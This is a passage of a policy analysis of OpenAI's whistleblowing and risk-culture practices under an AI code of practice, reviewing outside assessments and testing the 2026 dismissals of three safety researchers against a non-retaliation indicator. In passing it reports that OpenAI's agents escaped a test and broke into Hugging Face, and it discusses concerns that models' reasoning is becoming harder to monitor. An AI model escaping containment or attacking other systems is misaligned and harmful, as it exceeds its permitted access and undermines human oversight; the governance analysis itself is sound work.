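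In practice, the Irish board may have no say over whom the US company dismisses, and may not even hear about dismissals. The AI Office would probably send its questions to Dublin, while the personnel files and most of the witnesses would be in San Francisco. The Raising Concerns Policy avoids this problem because it applies to OpenAI and all its subsidiaries. OpenAI could avoid it under the Code too by stating that the US company will also follow Measure 8.3.

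### What outside reviewers found

The most detailed outside review is AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI first compared OpenAI's 2024 policy with the Whistleblower Directive and best-practice principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. Specialists in whistleblowing law and governance contributed, including Wim Vandekerckhove, who led work on ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems. AIWI sent its findings to OpenAI and later checked the new policy against its own 13 recommendations.

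It found that OpenAI had wholly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical: a bigger role for the Compliance team, a separate category for safety concerns, and deadlines for replies. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's. OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy when it received the findings, so it is unclear how much AIWI influenced the result. AIWI was slightly generous about the deadlines, since it did not mention that they apply only to misconduct.

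Serious gaps remain. OpenAI has not made its promise of non-retaliation legally binding beyond what the law already requires, nor does it warn staff in the policy that the promise may be unenforceable. It is unclear how independent Compliance is of executives and the legal team. An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no right of appeal and no direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI stressed that OpenAI may have better practices than it has written down, and called its own assessment preliminary.

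AIWI's co-founder has since become more critical of OpenAI. After the dismissals, Koch and two co-authors wrote in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that "OpenAI's actions keep contradicting its words". This criticism is about OpenAI's conduct, so it is compatible with AIWI's view that the written policy had improved.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scores whistleblowing policies out of 10 against a list of criteria. In July 2025, it gave OpenAI 3.56, the highest of the seven companies but far below the 8.35 it gave ISO 37002. By November, the institute had raised OpenAI's score to 4.8, just behind Google's 4.9. OpenAI did well on reporting channels but got zero for the governance of its whistleblowing system, which includes performance data, staff training and outside audits.

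OpenAI's score for protecting public disclosure rose from 0 to 10 between the two rounds, although the company had not published a new policy. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI had claimed full protection for disclosures to outsiders, a category that included journalists. The 10 was probably too generous, because OpenAI's supporting note cited only reports to government agencies, and in another answer the company acknowledged that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures.

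The July 2026 index, by contrast, looks too harsh. Using evidence up to 3 June, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 0 out of 10 for protecting people who report AI risks to regulators and specialised AI safety bodies, down from 10 in November. Yet OpenAI's policy protects reports to any authority that enforces the law, although it may not cover reports to bodies without such powers. The individual scores are therefore a rough guide at best. A panel of seven experts gave OpenAI a C for governance and accountability as a whole, behind Anthropic's B, but that grade also reflects matters other than whistleblowing.

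The index also examines how companies treat people who raise concerns. According to its 2026 entry for OpenAI, the company dismissed an executive in January, citing sexual discrimination, after she had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The entry does not establish that she was dismissed for her opposition, and it cites no report she made to an authority, so it is not evidence that OpenAI breached the non-retaliation indicator.

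### The first six indicators

Measure 8.3 does not require companies to publish proof of a healthy risk culture, so "not public" in this table does not mean that OpenAI has failed. The sixth indicator has two rows because the evidence for its two parts differs.

| Indicator | Public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaders set the tone | OpenAI has published its framework and expects managers to take concerns seriously. How leaders explain the framework to staff is unknown. | Partly shown |
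| 2. Staff can challenge decisions | The policy protects internal disagreement. Accounts of how this works in practice are mixed. | Partly shown |
| 3. Risk staff have independence and the right incentives | The Safety Advisory Group and two boards have defined roles, but leadership can overrule the group. Incentives are unknown. | Partly shown |
| 4. Surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns | No published results | Not public |
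| 5. Staff use internal channels and the company acts on reports | The channels exist, but OpenAI publishes no figures on reports or outcomes. | Not public |
| 6a. The whistleblower policy is easy to find | The policy is on OpenAI's website. | Shown |
| 6b. Workers receive a yearly notice about it | The policy contains no commitment to a yearly notice, and there is no public proof of one. | Not public |

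The mixed accounts for the second indicator come from the dismissed researchers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that until October 2026 staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They worried that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to do so. Their praise for the earlier culture carries some weight, because people in a dispute with a former employer have little reason to flatter it. Their worry about the current culture is harder to assess, since they no longer work there.

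On the third indicator, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. That power limits what the group can do when executives want to release a model, though it does not prove that the group's advice is biased.

OpenAI does not publish information about how staff use its reporting channels. This is not unusual, as none of the six companies in AIWI's transparency ratings publishes whistleblowing outcomes. But OpenAI could publish the number of reports, the time taken to resolve them and the number involving retaliation, all without identifying anyone.

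An anonymous staff survey would test the researchers' fear most directly. The Future of Life Institute's benchmark for good practice is that at least 70% of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. OpenAI would need to run a new survey, because one from before October 2026 would no longer settle the question.

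## Testing the 2026 dismissals against the pledge

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public on 1 October 2026. A member of Congress soon accused the company of firing whistleblowers. The non-retaliation indicator in Measure 8.3 is narrower than that accusation, so this section splits the indicator into steps and tries them on simple invented cases first.

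### A test in five steps

The indicator covers a case only if the answer to all five questions is yes.

1. Did the company do something that harmed the person, such as dismissing, demoting or suing them?
2. Did the person have information about systemic risks from the company's models, and did they get it through their work for the company?
3. Did they give that information to a competent authority? If "publishing" has its wider meaning, telling the public also counts.
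4. Did they have reasonable grounds to believe it was true?
5. Did the company act because of the report?

The last question is usually the hardest because it is about motive. An investigator would probably look at whether the managers knew about the report, how soon after it they acted, and whether they had punished other people for the same alleged misconduct.

In all four invented cases, someone at OpenAI discovers that thieves could easily copy the company's most capable model.

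If an engineer in Dublin reports this through the AI Office's whistleblower channel and her manager demotes her a month later because of the report, the non-retaliation indicator covers her. If she reported anonymously, OpenAI may answer that nobody knew she had made the report, and she would need evidence that her manager had guessed. She can also use the Whistleblower Directive, which puts the burden of proof on her employer.

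If OpenAI dismisses a researcher in San Francisco for making the same report, the indicator covers him too, because it doesn't depend on where a person works. But unlike the Dublin engineer, he may have no legal claim.

If another San Francisco researcher warns an outside evaluator about a risk and OpenAI dismisses her, the non-retaliation indicator does not cover her. An evaluator is not an authority, so this holds however serious and accurate her warning was. The indicator about the independence of risk staff might be relevant if OpenAI had assigned her to work with that evaluator. It would help her much less if she had chosen the evaluator herself and sent it confidential files.

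The fourth person raises the problem only with his managers, who take him off the project and stop inviting him to meetings. This is harmful treatment, but no authority received a report, so the non-retaliation indicator does not apply. Two other indicators fit his case well: staff should be able to challenge decisions about risk, and the company should respond appropriately to internal reports. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy also forbids this treatment.

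| Invented case | Did an authority receive the report? | Does the non-retaliation indicator apply? | Other relevant indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin engineer demoted for using the AI Office channel | Yes | Yes | Open challenge |
| San Francisco researcher dismissed for using the AI Office channel | Yes | Yes | Open challenge |
| San Francisco researcher dismissed for telling an outside evaluator | No | No | Perhaps independence of risk staff |
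| Researcher sidelined after an internal report | No | No | Open challenge; internal reporting |

### How the dismissals happened

The background is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigate on its premises for six days. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

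The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, and OpenAI confirmed them that day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The company said the three employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not identify the information or the outside organisation involved.

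On 8 October, the researchers published their open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. The individual accounts they posted on social media describe three quite different situations.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak said OpenAI told him only verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues added that OpenAI was still writing its internal rules during the investigation, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood.

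Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. Messages for both accounts appeared in one inbox, and she opened a sensitive message by accident. She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

Balesni was working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models "monitorable", meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch misbehaviour. He said he had coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to Koch and his co-authors, Balesni was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

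OpenAI replied on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) adds that OpenAI described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. The company denied ever dismissing employees for raising concerns and praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but gave no details.

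More details emerged later in October. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, in which they had turned on disappearing messages. OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, so using them doesn't show that the researchers shared confidential information, but it makes their denial harder to check.

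### Applying the five steps

Dismissal is harmful treatment, so the case passes the first step.

The second step depends on what information the researchers shared, which is still unclear. Korbak's work with METR concerned agents that had escaped a test and attacked another company, and information about that would almost certainly count as being about systemic risk. Model designs are a less clear case, because a design may be only a trade secret but can also reveal a danger if it makes a model harder to monitor. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, had published an article about such concerns over OpenAI's Astra model. The researchers deny being its source. In Wang's case, there may be no report to protect, because opening an email does not give information to anyone.

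The case appears to fail at the third step. METR and Redwood are private organisations, and so are the AI companies Balesni dealt with. None of the researchers has publicly described reporting to the AI Office, the California Attorney General or any other authority. If one of them made such a report before the dismissals and OpenAI knew about it, the case would be much stronger.

The wider meaning of "publishing" could offer another way to satisfy this step. All three researchers had posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before OpenAI dismissed them, according to The Straits Times. Those posts might count if they contained information about systemic risks that the researchers had learned at work. But neither OpenAI nor the researchers gave the posts as a reason for the dismissals. The open letter cannot have been a reason, because it came a week after the dismissals. On the wider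 reading, the letter might still be protected against later retaliation, such as a lawsuit, to the extent that it contains information about systemic risks.

Korbak and Balesni should have little difficulty with the fourth step. OpenAI had confirmed the Hugging Face incident. The letter also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describing the ability to monitor models' reasoning as "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". OpenAI would struggle to argue that Balesni's similar worry was unreasonable.

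On the fifth step, the two sides may be describing the same conduct in different words. If Korbak told METR more than his managers wanted, he could fairly say that he lost his job for talking to METR, while OpenAI could say that he broke its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI's denial that the cause was "raising safety concerns or speaking out" doesn't settle this, because it could be true even if OpenAI dismissed him for sharing too much with an evaluator.

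On the public evidence, the non-retaliation indicator does not clearly apply to any of the three cases. Korbak's case most resembles that of the hypothetical researcher who told an outside evaluator, except that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to deal with METR. If his account is accurate, the dispute is about how he did an authorised job.

### Open challenge and independence

The indicators about open challenge and independence apply even when no one has made a report to an authority. They also depend on more than OpenAI's motive, because a dismissal for a legitimate reason can still make other staff afraid to speak.

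The researchers' argument is mainly about uncertainty. They wrote that if OpenAI can suddenly dismiss people for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone else has to guess what is allowed. Wang argued more strongly that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". This is plausible, particularly for whoever takes over Korbak's role. That person must answer an evaluator's questions frankly while investigating the company's own failure, which will be harder if the previous contact lost his job over such conversations.

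But the evidence of a chilling effect comes from people who no longer work at OpenAI. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which suggests that staff were not generally afraid to disagree openly, though they signed before the dismissals. OpenAI can also argue that independence means freedom to judge risks and doesn't include a right to decide who may see confidential information.

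Korbak's dismissal would be weak evidence of an unhealthy culture if OpenAI had told him exactly what he could share and he ignored it, but much stronger evidence if managers were making up the rules during the investigation, as the letter suggests. OpenAI calls its policies "clear" but has not published the rules that applied to the investigation.

Another episode may reveal more about how OpenAI responds to challenge. In a letter to Altman on 29 October, House Democrats cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach because they believed OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. There is no suggestion that OpenAI punished the two, so this isn't a retaliation claim. But if the report is accurate, staff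 were able to raise a serious concern and executives still put the schedule first, which would count against OpenAI on the indicators about acting on internal reports and discouraging excessive risk-taking.

One other dismissal since OpenAI signed the Code, that of Ryan Beiermeister, has led to a public dispute over safety and retaliation. Beiermeister, an executive, had opposed ChatGPT's erotica feature. She denies OpenAI's allegation that she discriminated against a male employee, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. Her case would probably fail the second step, because sexual content in a chatbot is not obviously a systemic risk. It is relevant to open challenge only if her opposition to the feature contributed to her dismissal.

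### Were they whistleblowers?

Within days of the news, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and asked what it was hiding. In the letter of 29 October, he and 19 colleagues still called the three dismissed workers "apparent whistleblowers".

Nolan also quotes Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, who was more cautious. Bullock said that California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one. He added that this did not make the dismissals right, and that he would wait for more facts.

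Bullock's legal point matches the wording of the non-retaliation indicator, which also leaves out private recipients. His view about what the law should be is more debatable. A general right to send confidential material to any AI safety group would leave companies little control over where the material went next. But there is a good case for a narrower protection for staff who speak honestly to an evaluator the company has invited in. Without it, a company can choose the evaluator and then punish an employee for being too frank with that evaluator.

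The word "whistleblower" also doesn't fit the researchers' own account very well. They say they did their jobs with senior people's knowledge and disclosed nothing confidential, and they don't claim to have exposed secret wrongdoing. If their account is true, OpenAI treated them unfairly, but they may not have made the kind of disclosure that whistleblower rules protect.

In a commentary of 12 October, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch argued that the dismissals show why AI companies should not police themselves. Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea on 12 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. They wrote that OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after he signed it. They also listed incidents that OpenAI disclosed late, or only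 after outsiders had found them.

That record is a good reason not to take OpenAI's account on trust, but it is not evidence about what the three researchers did. An AI company could support outside evaluation and still have a legitimate complaint against an employee who shared designs without permission.

According to Chan, OpenAI defended the dismissals by saying that its work would be impossible without "a high degree of trust". OpenAI has solid reasons to guard its secrets. Its designs are valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and the AI Act requires it to secure its most capable models. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The arrest may have made managers quicker to suspect a leak.

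But the company has applied one general description, mishandling sensitive information, to three people whose accounts have little in common. Leaking a model's design would be grave misconduct at almost any technology company, while opening a misdirected email and reporting it within minutes would not. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding the details, including the researchers' privacy, but it could still explain which rule each person broke without revealing the sensitive information. Until it does, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the punishment was proportionate.

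### What followed

In their letter, Casar and his colleagues asked 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Full answers would settle much of the second and fifth steps of the test.

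Official inquiries have focused on OpenAI's models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta issued a subpoena around the time of the dismissals in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither inquiry is about the researchers. The AI Office is not known to have asked about them either, and the researchers do not appear to have sued.

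The clearest development concerns outside evaluators. In their letter, the researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting evaluators' access. OpenAI answered on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. In mid-November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four of them: METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research (which Balesni had helped to found). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

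OpenAI did not cut off METR, and its agreements with assessors weaken the suggestion that it dismissed the researchers to end outside scrutiny. The agreements may also make evaluators less dependent on one helpful employee. But they do not by themselves protect a worker who talks to an assessor. The assessors are private organisations, so the non-retaliation indicator would not cover that conversation.

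The researchers had also asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI is not known to have changed the Raising Concerns Policy, which still doesn't specify who can authorise such contacts. Assessors now work inside the company, so many more employees may need this information.
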